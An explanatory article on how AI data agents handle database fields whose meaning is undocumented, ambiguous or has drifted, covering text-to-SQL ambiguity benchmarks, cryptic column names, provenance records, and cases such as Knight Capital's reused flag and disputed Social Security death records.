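# How an AI agent should act on company data whose meaning is undocumented or ambiguous

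## Data agents and the meaning of a field

A data agent is an AI system that answers questions or carries out tasks by exploring, querying and sometimes changing databases. For example, a sales manager types "how many customers did we lose last quarter?", and the agent finds the relevant tables, writes and runs a query, and replies with a number or a chart. Companies used to send such requests to analysts, who knew which of several similar tables to trust and what the odd codes in them meant, or at least knew whom to ask. An agent usually starts without that knowledge, and very often nobody has written it down. How it should act then is a question about both databases and decisions under uncertainty.

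Companies are adopting these agents quickly, though the published figures are patchy. Snowflake, which runs cloud data warehouses (large central databases for analysis), sells CoWork, a product that lets staff work with company data in conversational language. On Snowflake's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in September, the chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said CoWork had 5,800 accounts, when the company had 14,554 customers. Wheatley reported in *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss* (2026) that CoWork had 8,500 accounts by the start of December, more than 2,700 of them new that quarter. Neither count shows how many people in an account use the product, or how often.

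Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) draws mainly on the company's customer data for the year to October 2025. It reports that the share of new databases that AI agents created on Neon, a database service Databricks bought in 2025, rose from 0.1% to 80% in two years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The figure covers only one service, on which agents can set up short-lived databases for new applications, and can't be generalized to the older databases in which companies keep their accounts and orders.

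*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly credits QueryGPT, Uber's tool for turning English questions into database queries, with over 1.2 million queries a month. According to *QueryGPT*, Uber's own account of the tool, 1.2 million is the monthly total for the company's whole data platform, including queries written without QueryGPT.

### Tables, columns and codes

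Most business records are stored in relational databases, which arrange data in tables. A table resembles a spreadsheet with fixed headings. Each row describes one thing, such as an order or an account, and each column (also called a "field") holds one kind of fact about it. Many columns hold codes, short values that stand for something longer, as M might stand for "married" or "monthly". The schema is the list of tables and columns, with their names, their types (whole number, date, text of one character) and any declared links between tables. A database can run without a data dictionary, which is a document or a set of comments inside the database where people explain what each column means, what units it uses and what each code stands for.

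Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, give a small example of how a question becomes a query. Their table, `Orders`, has five columns: `order_id`, `customer_id`, `order_date`, `year` and `amount`. A user wants the number of orders in 2023. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, that is

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;`

Here `COUNT(*)` counts rows, and the `WHERE` part keeps only the rows whose `year` column holds 2023. Researchers call the step from sentence to query text-to-SQL. It is easy here because the column has a plain English name and Dave and colleagues describe every column, in effect providing a small data dictionary. But they describe `amount` only as the total monetary amount, so an agent reporting revenue would not know the currency or whether the total includes tax.

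### How a data agent works

Translating one sentence into one query is only part of the job. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, defines a data agent by a longer list of duties: it retrieves, transforms, joins and summarises data as well as querying it, and it acts on the data too. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents*, write the general form as

A: (T, D, E, M) → O

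where the agent A takes a task T, raw data D, an environment E (the database software and other tools) and one or more large language models M, and produces an output O. A large language model is the kind of AI behind chatbots, a program that generates text and code after training on enormous amounts of both. The formula has no separate term for what the data means. The agent has to get that from somewhere among its inputs, or from a person.

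Most agents work in a loop in which the model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool and reads the result. The agents that Ma and colleagues tested had tools for listing the available databases, running queries, running Python programs and returning a final answer. One of the test datasets concerns book reviews. The researchers split it between two database systems, moved some facts about each book into a free-text column, and altered the identifiers so that book 123 is `bid_123` in one table and `bref_123` in the other. In the run they illustrate, the agent's third tool call extracts each book's language from the free text, and its fifth reconciles the two sets of identifiers. The two most accurate of the five models spent about a fifth of their tool calls on exploring the data, and agents that explored much less or much more did worse.

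Agents can also catch some of their own errors. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one that OpenAI's staff use on the company's own data. If an intermediate result looks wrong, for instance because a bad filter has left no rows, the agent investigates and tries again. This helps with errors that produce visibly wrong results, but not with a wrong number that is about the right size.

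How much of this a person sees depends on the agent's autonomy, which Luo and colleagues grade from Level 0 (people do everything) to Level 5 (people do nothing). At Level 1, the system suggests a query and a person runs it. At Level 2, it runs queries itself within a workflow that people designed. At Level 3, which Luo and colleagues consider the current research frontier, it also designs the workflow, under supervision. *Agents That Know Too Much* points out that the user of a simple question-to-query tool could at least read the one query it produces. Someone who knows the company might then notice that the tool has picked the wrong column. A supervisor is far less likely to notice this when an agent runs forty queries in a morning. Luo and colleagues add that data agents work within multi-stage pipelines, so an early error can spread unnoticed into whatever other people build on the result.

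Researchers usually score this work by execution accuracy, the share of tasks in which the agent's SQL returns the same result as a reference query that is taken to be correct. *ReToolSQL* (2026) defines a match as set equality between the two outputs, so the queries themselves can be worded differently. The BIRD benchmark, introduced in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023), has 12,751 pairs of questions and reference queries over 95 databases from 37 professional fields. *Spider 2.0* (2024) poses 632 problems from real company workflows, often over schemas with more than a thousand columns. In the Snowflake-hosted version described in *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), the system being tested receives the question, the schema, and supporting documentation that many companies could not supply.

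### Why the schema leaves the meaning out

Database software uses a column's name to find the column and its type to store, sort and compare the values. It needs nothing more to run a query, so the people who create a table don't have to record what the values mean. An engineer can add a rule, for example that a status column may hold only the letters A, C and P, but the rule doesn't define what the letters mean. If the company later changes what C stands for, the column's type stays the same and every old query still runs.

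Often only the people who designed a table knew what its fields meant. Nagarajan and Altman note in *DBAutoDoc* (2026) that names like `cust_cd`, `trn_amt_3` and `flg_b` made sense to developers who have long since left. They use the term "dark databases" for working systems with no declared links between tables, no comments, no data dictionary and no diagram, and they say that company acquisitions and migrations from old systems routinely produce them. They estimate that documenting a database of several hundred tables by hand takes weeks and costs $12,000 to $48,000, which probably explains much of the missing documentation. They call dark databases common, but they built a tool for documenting them, base the claim on their own clients, and concede that no large-scale study has counted them.

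Companies with good engineering have this problem too. OpenAI's data platform holds about 70,000 datasets, and one employee quoted by Xu and colleagues complains of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ. Some tables include logged-out users and others don't, so two tables with identical schemas could give different user counts, each correct for some purpose. Xu and colleagues concluded that a table's true meaning is found in the code that produces it, because that is where engineers decided which records to keep, and they had their agent read the code. That seems right for a company that still has its code and can match it to its tables.

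Some meaning was never recorded in any system. Ma and colleagues studied requests from companies that had their own definitions of ordinary business terms. A "power user", for example, might be someone above the 80th percentile in use of the product's features who also manages several projects and logs in often. An agent can't infer that cutoff from column names. Companies also often strip away business context when they pull records out of the application that held them. MIT Sloan's *Why a semantic layer is pivotal to your AI strategy* recommends addressing this with a semantic layer, a maintained set of definitions that ties business terms to tables, columns and formulas.

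### One code, two meanings

Suppose a retailer keeps its customer accounts in a table, `account`, with a one-character column, `status_cd`. Many rows hold the value C. Until 2019, C meant "closed". In that year the company migrated to a new system whose designers used C for "current", and the engineers copied the old rows across as they were. C therefore still means "closed" on an account from 2014 and means "current" on an account from 2021. Nobody wrote this down. A second table has a column, `active_flag`, which looks as though it ought to settle the matter, but for some accounts it conflicts with `status_cd` whichever way one reads the C. Four of the accounts might look like this, with a last column that the agent cannot see:

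| Account | Created | `status_cd` | `active_flag` | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 2014 | C | N | closed |
| 1388 | 2017 | C | Y | closed |
| 7720 | 2021 | C | Y | current |
| 8105 | 2023 | C | N | current |

The agent gets two tasks. A manager wants the number of closed accounts for an internal slide, and another wants the closed accounts deleted. "Closed" begins with a C, the column's name suggests a status code, and so the obvious queries are

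`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM account WHERE status_cd = 'C';`

`DELETE FROM account WHERE status_cd = 'C';`

Both are valid SQL and run without errors. On these four rows, the first returns 4 instead of the correct 2, and the second deletes two current customers along with the two closed accounts. In the full table, the same filter would also miss any newer accounts that are closed, because the new system must mark them with a different code.

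Relying on `active_flag` instead gives a count of 2, because two accounts have the value N. That count is correct, so the query would pass a test of execution accuracy on this sample. But the two accounts are 1041 and 8105, and 8105 belongs to a current customer. This makes no difference to the slide, but an agent that deleted the same two accounts would remove a live record and leave a dead one in place. The evidence about what C means is the same in both tasks, but a mistake in the second does much more harm. How much more depends on whether the retailer has a backup and whether anyone notices in time to use it.

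The agent has three options. It can infer the meaning from evidence it gathers itself, then act on it. Here it might group the C accounts by year of creation and look for recent purchases. If most of the C accounts created after 2019 are still buying things, C probably doesn't mean "closed" for them. It can also ask a person to clarify, ideally whoever looks after the `account` table. Or it can abstain, which means declining to do some or all of what was requested and explaining why.

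OpenAI's agent, as Xu and colleagues describe it, asks a clarifying question when a request is unclear and uses a sensible default if nobody replies. If a user asks about business growth without giving dates, the agent may assume the last seven or 30 days, and it lists its assumptions next to the answer. This is reasonable for a date range but would be reckless for the retailer's deletion, because the table owner's silence is no reason to suppose that C means "closed". The retailer's agent could instead infer that the meaning changed in 2019, give the manager a count with that assumption stated beside it, and leave every account in place until the owner replies.

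## Ambiguous schemas: one request, several possible columns

The retailer's manager knows what a closed account is, but the agent has two columns, `status_cd` and `active_flag`, that might record that an account is closed. This is schema ambiguity, where a clear request can be mapped to the database in several ways that give different results.

### The formal definition

Let q be the request, D the database and K any further knowledge that comes with them, such as a data dictionary. Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, define

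f(q, D, K) = {s ∈ S : s correctly answers q on D, given K}

where S is the set of all valid, non-equivalent SQL queries on D. Two queries are non-equivalent if they would return different results on at least one possible state of the database. The request is ambiguous if f(q, D, K) has two or more members, and unanswerable if it has none. The definition extends one from *NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!* (2024), by Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues, which did not include K.

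For the closed accounts, an agent might consider at least four conditions. On the four sample rows, they select these accounts:

| Condition | Accounts selected | Count |
|---|---|---|
| `status_cd = 'C'` | 1041, 1388, 7720, 8105 | 4 |
| `active_flag = 'N'` | 1041, 8105 | 2 |
| `status_cd = 'C' AND active_flag = 'N'` | 1041, 8105 | 2 |
| `status_cd = 'C' AND created < 2019` | 1041, 1388 | 2 |

No two of these queries are equivalent, even though three of them return a count of 2. So a request may still be ambiguous when an agent's candidate queries all give the same result. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) uses a narrower test, under which queries are non-equivalent only if their actual results differ. That test is good enough for the manager's slide, but risky for a query that someone will save and run again next month, when the rows have changed.

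A more serious weakness is that the definition gives a far-fetched reading as much weight as one that nearly everybody would choose. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) instead treats the possible queries as a probability distribution and calls a request ambiguous when several interpretations are equally likely.

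People disagree about which questions are ambiguous. Floratou and colleagues had two people look for ambiguity in the 272 questions of KaggleDBQA, a text-to-SQL benchmark. At least one of them flagged 112 questions, or 41.1%, but they agreed on only about 62% of the labels. If both figures describe the same 272 questions, both people flagged only about nine of the same ones. The 41.1% is therefore better read as the share of questions that somebody might find ambiguous. Schema ambiguity accounted for 36.6% of the 112. One example is "Where is the most dangerous area?", asked of a table with two geographical columns, `Location` and `LSOA` (a small statistical district).

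### Underspecified, unanswerable or just hard

An underspecified request leaves out something needed to determine what the user wants. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to "rank the products" that omits the criterion. The paper applies the term to any request with several plausible interpretations, but the narrower sense is more useful here because it shows whom to ask. Only the user can say how to rank the products. When the schema is ambiguous, the user may be unable to help. The manager has probably never heard of `status_cd`, so the person to ask is whoever maintains the table.

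The boundary isn't always clear. One BIRD question is about test takers from "Fresno schools", but Fresno is both a city and a county in California, and the database has a column for each. *AMBISQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the ambiguity to an unclear mapping to the database, while *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) lists it under question ambiguity. A rough test is to imagine the database without one of the two columns. "Fresno" could still mean the city or the county, so at least part of the ambiguity is in the request. By contrast, the manager's "closed" would be just as clear if the retailer dropped `active_flag`.

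An unanswerable request has no correct query. Floratou and colleagues describe a table that records each singer's cause of death and, in a column called `year`, the year of their first album. If a user asks how many singers died of covid in 2021, a model is likely to filter on `year = 2021` and return a number. The number is wrong because the table doesn't record the year of death.

"How many underage patients were examined?" is harder to classify. *PRACTIQ* (Dong, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) treats a question like this as ambiguous because the cutoff for "underage" could be various ages. Sullutrone and colleagues would probably call it unanswerable if the hospital has a fixed age limit that appears in neither D nor K, since they classify questions with missing objective facts or policies that way. An agent should ask which age the user means if the question is ambiguous, but explain that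 a definition is missing if it is unanswerable.

A request is hard, rather than ambiguous, if it has one correct query that is difficult to find. Renggli and colleagues give an example that involves both problems. A one-character column, `active`, can hold T (true), F (false) or S (suspended), but the schema records only that it holds one character. For "Get me the first names of inactive people", an agent might look for rows where the value is F, is N, is not T or is not Y. The agent can rule out N and Y by listing the values in the column, so that part of the problem is only hard. It still has to decide whether a suspended person is inactive, which the list of values can't settle.

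A BIRD question about "the driver with the most points scored" falls between hard and ambiguous. According to *Human-Level Text-to-SQL*, the reference query uses a `points` column with results for each race, while the model used another `points` column with cumulative standings. If the user had one definite total in mind, the question would only be hard, because someone who studied both tables could work out how the columns relate. But "most points" could also refer to a race, a season or a career, and studying the tables would not show which one the user meant.

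### The ABISS taxonomy

Sullutrone and colleagues sort problem questions by cause into eight categories, five for ambiguous questions and three for unanswerable ones. The examples here use a university database.

| Category | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure ambiguity | Ambiguous | "Professors and students in engineering", where the professors may or may not have to be in engineering too |
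| Semantic mapping ambiguity | Ambiguous | A request for students' email addresses, when there are columns for personal and institutional ones |
| Lexical vagueness | Ambiguous | "List recent courses" |
| Missing user knowledge | Ambiguous | "What are my courses?", from a user whose identity the agent doesn't know |
| Conflicting knowledge | Ambiguous | A question about student performance, when K holds two incompatible definitions of it |
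| Missing schema elements | Unanswerable | A request for administrative staff, whom the database leaves out |
| Missing external knowledge | Unanswerable | A request for letter grades, when the database has numbers and no conversion rule |
| Improper question | Unanswerable | A question about tomorrow's weather |

Three of the categories split in two, which makes eleven subcategories. Schema ambiguity falls under semantic mapping. The categories that involve K are the main novelty.

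Sullutrone and colleagues had three language models write candidate test questions, then put the questions through ten checks. Because a model asked to write an ambiguous question may produce one that is only difficult, they kept an ambiguous question only if the reference queries for its two readings returned different results and another model could reach each result when told the intended reading. Just over a third of the candidates survived, leaving 5,855 questions, with the two readings of an ambiguous question counted separately. Two experts who checked a sample of 130 agreed with the assigned category in 90.8% of cases and found both readings of an ambiguous question natural in 84.3%. The ten models tested classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable.

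The taxonomy draws on three earlier datasets. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, AmbiQT, which was made by editing the databases of Spider, an older benchmark whose column names usually match the words in the questions. For example, a column was replaced with two whose names are near-synonyms, so that either could answer the original question. AmbiQT has 1,240 examples of this kind and 1,417 in which either of two tables could answer the question. In another 288, it is unclear whether the query must join a second table. In the remaining 101, the query could use a stored total or average or compute one from the rows.

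Saparina and Lapata object that adding, say, a "Scriptwriters" table with the same contents as "Screenwriters" makes a database unrealistic. Exact copies are a poor test, because querying either table returns the same answer. But near-copies are common in companies. At OpenAI, for example, some tables differ only in whether they include logged-out users.

For AMBROSIA, Saparina and Lapata generated 846 new databases and had people write the questions. Some questions are grammatically ambiguous. "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean a separate list for each gym or only the activities that all gyms share. Others are vague, as when "banking institution" might mean a bank, a branch or both. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) attributes the ambiguity in AmbiQT to schema design and the ambiguity in AMBROSIA to language. That is roughly right, although the ambiguity of AMBROSIA's vague questions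 also depends on which tables exist.

PRACTIQ added unanswerable questions and conversation. Dong and colleagues defined four ambiguous and four unanswerable categories and produced about 2,800 conversations, most of which include a clarifying question and the user's reply. In some, the assistant answers without asking. For example, if a user wants the maximum capacity of all stadiums and the table has both standing and seating capacity, it returns both. This saves the user a step and has almost no downside, at least where there are only two candidates and the task is to report a number.

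### When a convention settles the question but the agent can't see it

Suppose one of the retailer's engineers still has a note explaining the 2019 migration. Whether the request for closed accounts is ambiguous then depends on whose knowledge K stands for. If K is everything the company knows, only one query is correct and the request is unambiguous. If K is only what the agent can read, the request is ambiguous, because the agent has no grounds for choosing among several queries.

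The retailer's request can therefore change ABISS category when K changes, even if the request and the data stay the same. If K is empty, the meaning of C counts as missing external knowledge, and the request is unanswerable. If K contains undated code lists from the old and new systems, the agent faces conflicting knowledge, and the request is ambiguous. Adding the engineer's note to K makes the request answerable.

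"Unanswerable" is a reasonable label in a test where the missing fact is out of reach and the best response is to explain what is missing. It fits a company less well, because there the agent can often fill a gap in K by searching further or asking the right person. AMBROSIA's definition of ambiguity assumes that the schema and values are known, and it excludes ambiguity that comes from data management. A high score on AMBROSIA is therefore weak evidence that an agent could handle `status_cd`.

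More knowledge doesn't always help, either. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced every table and column name in 30 databases with a meaningless code such as `c_06e4c`. Their agent worked through a semantic layer. In one version, they left the layer's descriptions unchanged, so 213 of the 2,312 cited names that no longer existed. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent solved 69.1% of the tasks in that version, compared with 79.0% when the descriptions were up to date. About half of the loss came from queries that used the old names.

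A database rejects a query that names a nonexistent column, so the agent could notice that mistake. The database raises no error when a query relies on an outdated meaning. If the only entry in K is an old data dictionary that defines C as "closed", only one query is correct *given K*. The request is therefore unambiguous under the formal definition, but an agent that runs that query deletes two current customers.

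### Cryptic names

An agent can misread a column that has a single, settled meaning if the column's name doesn't make that meaning clear. In *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026), a table called `molecule` records whether a compound causes cancer as a plus or minus sign in a column called `label`. A model got a question about carcinogenic compounds wrong, but wrote the correct query after the researchers renamed the table and called the column `carcinogenic_flag`. Neither the question nor the data was ambiguous, but the agent needed a data dictionary that defined `label`.

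In *DoubleAgent*, Elkholy, Eckmann and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Spider 2.0-Cryptic to measure how much such names matter. They took 50 databases from the Snowflake-hosted version of Spider 2.0, with 259,482 columns and 276 questions. They split every table and column name into words, had a language model turn each word into a German abbreviation of two to six letters, and rejoined the abbreviations. `TOTAL_AMOUNT` became `GSM_BTG`, from *Gesamt* and *Betrag*. The style imitates the business software of SAP, a German company. The data and questions stayed the same, so any drop in accuracy must come from the names.

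They also built DoubleAgent, an agent that can query the database and a knowledge graph in the same loop, for up to 25 steps. A knowledge graph stores facts as linked items, and this one links each cryptic name to a readable name and a description. The comparison agent, Spider-Agent, has no graph. Both used the same language model, GPT-5-Mini. Some tests also supplied documents with background knowledge, which about a fifth of the questions draw on. The figures are execution accuracy:

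| Agent | Documents | Readable names | Cryptic names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Agent | No | 41.6% | 10.9% |
| DoubleAgent | No | 51.5% | 43.6% |
| Spider-Agent | Yes | 53.6% | 29.3% |
| DoubleAgent without the graph | Yes | 54.4% | 40.9% |
| DoubleAgent | Yes | 60.4% | 55.1% |

Elkholy and colleagues say the result restored accuracy from 10.9% to 43.6%, but those figures come from two different agents. DoubleAgent is better at this even without its graph, because it retries failed queries and works out some names by trial and error. The rise from 40.9% to 55.1% is the fairer measure of what the graph contributes. With the graph, errors in finding the right tables and columns fell from 83 to 44. The graph was also unusually good, because Elkholy and colleagues made it from the original readable names. It therefore held the correct translation of every abbreviation, which few companies could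 supply.

Their test on a real SAP S/4HANA system is more realistic in this respect. It used 516 questions, and the agent wrote its requests in OData, a protocol for requesting data from web services, instead of SQL. No live system was available, so they counted a request as correct only if it matched the reference in its data source, filters and selected fields. A knowledge graph raised accuracy from 31.8% to 46.9%. More than half the requests were still wrong, most often because the agent picked the wrong service out of thousands.

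Khoeurn and colleagues found that bad schema names matter little when an agent has a complete dictionary. Their agent could use the semantic layer to look up the table and column for any business term. With that lookup, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 88.4% of 135 tasks under the original names and 87.4% when meaningless codes replaced them. Without it, the agent had to guess names it couldn't see, and its success rate fell from 76.8% with the original names to 22.2% with the codes.

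Cryptic names are mostly a problem of missing K, and translating them solves most of it, but the schema can still be ambiguous afterward. An agent may learn that `GSM_BTG` means "total amount" and then find another column that fits the request just as well.

### Producing several readings instead of one

An agent can't show a user the alternative readings of a request if its model writes a query for only one of them. Language models write a query one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Beam search uses these probabilities to build several queries in parallel and return the most probable ones. Bhaskar and colleagues found that the top five queries usually differ in trivial ways, such as the form of a name, and seldom include both valid readings.

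In *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity*, Jiang, Mitsopoulou and colleagues (2026) give the example of the request "Show German books", which could mean books by German authors or books from German publishers. The model chooses between them in a single step, when it writes the name of the table to join. If it gives `author` nearly all the probability at that step, the search drops `publisher` and never recovers it.

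Their remedy works at that step and needs no further training. Before any requests arrive, the program measures how similar in meaning each pair of tables or columns is, using numerical representations of their names. It also stores all the names in a tree, so that it can tell when the model is partway through writing one and which tokens could validly come next. It then adjusts the score z of each valid token d, other than the model's favorite, q:

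z′(d) = z(d) + α · (z(q) − z(r)) · sim(q, d)

Here r is the runner-up, α is a setting between 0 and 1, and sim(q, d) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the names that each token could lead to.

Suppose the scores are 10 for `author`, 5 for `warehouse` and 4 for `publisher`, and α is 0.8. The gap between the top two is 5, so the largest possible boost is 4. If `publisher` has a similarity of 0.9 to `author`, its score rises to 7.6, while `warehouse`, with a similarity of 0.1, rises to 5.4. The probability of `publisher` goes from about 0.25% to 8%, which gives it a chance of remaining in the search. Because the boost is always smaller than the gap, the method can't change the model's top-scoring choice at that step.

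Jiang and colleagues combined this with beam search and removed duplicates that differed only in syntax. With Qwen3.6-27B, the largest of their three models, both readings appeared in the top five for 47.4% of AmbiQT's column questions, up from 32.4%. The share rose from 29.5% to 53.1% for competing tables, and from 13.8% to 25.8% for AMBROSIA's vague questions. On a smaller model, the method took only about 10% longer than ordinary beam search. The gains are large for the added time, but the list is still missing at least one valid reading for about half of the column questions and most of the vague ones, so a user who picks from it may never see the right option.

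The method also depends on informative names, since abbreviations like `GSM_BTG` give it little to compare. It varies only the tables and columns in a query, not the values. For the retailer, it might suggest `active_flag` as an alternative to `status_cd`, but it cannot suggest that C means different things on accounts from 2014 and 2021.

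## Changed meanings and missing provenance

The retailer's `status_cd` column changed meaning in 2019, so choosing the right column doesn't solve the retailer's problem. This is semantic drift, a change in what a field's values mean while its name and type stay the same. *Semantic heterogeneity as a result of domain evolution* (Ventrone, 1991) describes cases where the meaning of values changes over time and no simple mapping from old values to new ones corrects the data. The retailer's C is such a case, because neither "closed" nor "current" is the correct replacement for every C.

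Schema changes and distribution shifts are easy to confuse with drift. In a schema change, someone adds, renames or removes a column, or changes its type. In a distribution shift, the values keep their meaning but some become more or less common.

| Change | Example | What an agent would see |
|---|---|---|
| Schema change | Engineers rename `status_cd` to `acct_status` | Old queries fail |
| Distribution shift | A recession doubles the number of closures | More accounts with the code for "closed" |
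| Semantic drift | C changes from "closed" to "current" | Perhaps more accounts with a C, but no error |

A sudden rise in the number of Cs could therefore mean a recession or a new definition, and the agent needs other evidence to tell which.

One event can change both a table's schema and the meaning of its values. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google platform that simulates a company's history to test data agents. In its example, a coffee shop starts recording milk choices on its third day, in a new column called `milk_choice` that stays empty for earlier orders. The paper calls this schema drift, but the meaning of an empty value can change too. On day 2 it means nobody recorded the milk, while on day 5 it might mean the customer drank the coffee black. An agent asked what share of customers take milk could easily count everyone from the first two days as a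 black-coffee drinker.

### How meanings change

The simplest form of drift is a reused code, such as the retailer's C. Units can also change. Suppose the retailer stored order totals in dollars until a new payment system began storing them in cents. The average order would appear to grow a hundredfold, and somebody would notice. If the new system instead began including an 8% sales tax, the average would rise by 8%, which people could mistake for real growth.

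Default values are harder to spot because they look like data. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) keeps an electronic file, the Numident, with a record for everyone who has a Social Security number. Staff built it from paper files in the 1970s and typed X wherever a date was missing or illegible. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Review of Numident Death Information* (2024) gives the example of a date of death recorded as "XX/29/1962", which means that the person died but the month is unknown. The agency treated such dates as invalid and left 198,129 of these people out of the file of deaths that it shares with other agencies. That file uses zeros for unknown dates, so an agent working with both files would have to learn that "XX" in one means the same as "00" in the other.

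A company can also redefine a metric without changing the data. In one event that Zhang and colleagues simulate, a policy memo excludes staff-discount sales from revenue. A saved query that adds up all sales still runs, but its total no longer matches the company's definition of revenue. Last year's report may still use the old definition, so an agent comparing this year with last year has to find out whether the memo applies to both.

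Migrated records can carry the conventions of a system that no longer exists. When the Social Security Administration built the Numident, it used a special entry code for people whose paper records showed that they had already died. In the 1980s, officials doubted the accuracy of those records and left these people out of the new shared file of deaths. By 2016, about 8.7 million people had a date of death in the Numident but were missing from the shared file. Anyone who took that file for a complete list of the dead would have been badly wrong, and would have needed to know about the 1980s decision to understand why.

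### Knight Capital's reused flag

In 2012 a reused flag helped cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The system was an automated router that followed fixed rules, not an AI agent, but the case shows how much damage a valid value can do when two pieces of software give it different meanings. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

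Knight's router split customers' orders ("parent" orders) into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg did this for certain orders, and a counter stopped it once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

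In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. The engineers reused the yes/no flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so "yes" would now activate the new function. They meant to delete the old code. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

On August 1, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, a flag set to "yes" still activated Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending child orders after customers' orders were full. The router sent millions of child orders for 212 parent orders and bought or sold more than 397 million shares. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails, each mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff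 generally didn't read them.

The flag had the same name, type and permitted values on every server, but its meaning depended on which code read it, so it had two meanings at the same time. A data agent could meet the same problem if two applications write to one column under different conventions.

The reused flag was only one cause of the loss. If the technician had updated the eighth server, reusing the flag would probably have done no harm that day. The SEC faulted Knight's controls, including the lack of a check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC (2013).

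### What provenance records

Provenance is the record of where data came from, when, by what process and under whose authority. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for such records in W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013). The model has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a row in a table. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as a migration. An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, which could be a person, a company or a program. (This is a wider sense of "agent" than in "data agent".)

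Relations connect the three types. For the C on account 1041, which dates from 2014, a full record might look like this:

| Question | Relation in PROV | Answer for account 1041 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the source? | The row *was derived from* another entity | A row in the old customer system |
| When did it get here? | The time of its *generation* | March 2019 |
| What process produced it? | The row *was generated by* an activity | The migration, which followed a script that copied codes unchanged |
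| Who had authority? | The activity *was associated with* an agent, who *acted on behalf of* another | An engineer, on behalf of the head of customer accounts |

With this record, an agent would know that the C came from the old system, but it would still need that system's list of codes to learn that C meant "closed". Conversely, an agent can know exactly what a column means without knowing whether to trust its values. For example, a data dictionary may correctly define `active_flag` as "Y if the customer can place orders", but it won't show that the nightly job that updates the flag stopped running in 2022.

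Provenance records can be wrong too. W3C's provenance model doesn't specify when one thing counts as derived from another, so a person or a program has to assert the link. The model therefore allows a provenance record to have its own provenance, which would help an agent decide between two accounts of where a table came from.

Sadalage and Chandrasekaran (2026) argue in *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* that human analysts used to treat incomplete data with the skepticism it needs, while agents act on whatever they receive. The claim is too broad, since OpenAI's internal agent, for example, investigates results that look wrong, but it is a fair warning about values that look normal. People aren't always skeptical enough either, as a public argument about Social Security showed.

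### People with no date of death

In February 2025, President Donald Trump and his adviser Elon Musk drew the wrong conclusion from Social Security records that lacked a date of death, a field whose name needs little explanation. FOX 9's *Are millions of dead people really receiving Social Security benefits?* quotes Trump as saying that "millions and millions of people over 100 years old" were collecting Social Security. Musk wrote that the system had tens of millions of people marked as "ALIVE" who were definitely dead.

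The Social Security Administration's acting head, Lee Dudek, replied that these were people with no date of death on record, who were "not necessarily receiving benefits", according to CBS News' *New Social Security chief refutes claims of deceased people over 100*. The agency made the same point in March in *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025).

Auditors had already studied the problem. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) compared the Numident with the agency's records of payments and earnings:

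| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Born in 1920 or earlier, with no death information | 18.9 million |
| Of these, born in 1906 or earlier | 13.3 million |
| Of these 18.9 million, receiving no payments and with no earnings reported in 50 years | 18.4 million |
| Of these 18.9 million, receiving payments | About 44,000 |

Everyone in the second row would have been older than the oldest known living person. The auditors concluded that most of the 18.9 million had died decades ago, before deaths were reported electronically. The 44,000 who were receiving payments aren't necessarily a sign of fraud, because the Census Bureau estimated that about 86,000 people aged 100 or older were living in the United States. Since 2015, the agency has also automatically stopped payments to anyone older than 115, according to Fortune (2025).

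A data agent could repeat the mistake with one short query. If a user asked how many people over 100 receive benefits, the agent might count old records with an empty date of death and report 18.9 million. Counting only people who are currently being paid, according to the agency's payment records, would give about 44,000. To get this right, the agent would need to know that the Numident doesn't record who is being paid and that the date of death can be missing for reasons unrelated to whether the person is alive, but it wouldn't need a better definition of "date of death".

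Those reasons lie in how the data reached the file. The agency told the auditors that it collects death information to run its own programs and doesn't try to account for every death in the country. Some deaths it knew about were also missing from the Numident. About 1.7 million of the people had more than one Social Security number, and staff had entered the death under one number but not the other. For another 623,000, the agency had stopped the payments and entered the death in its payment records but hadn't copied it to the Numident.

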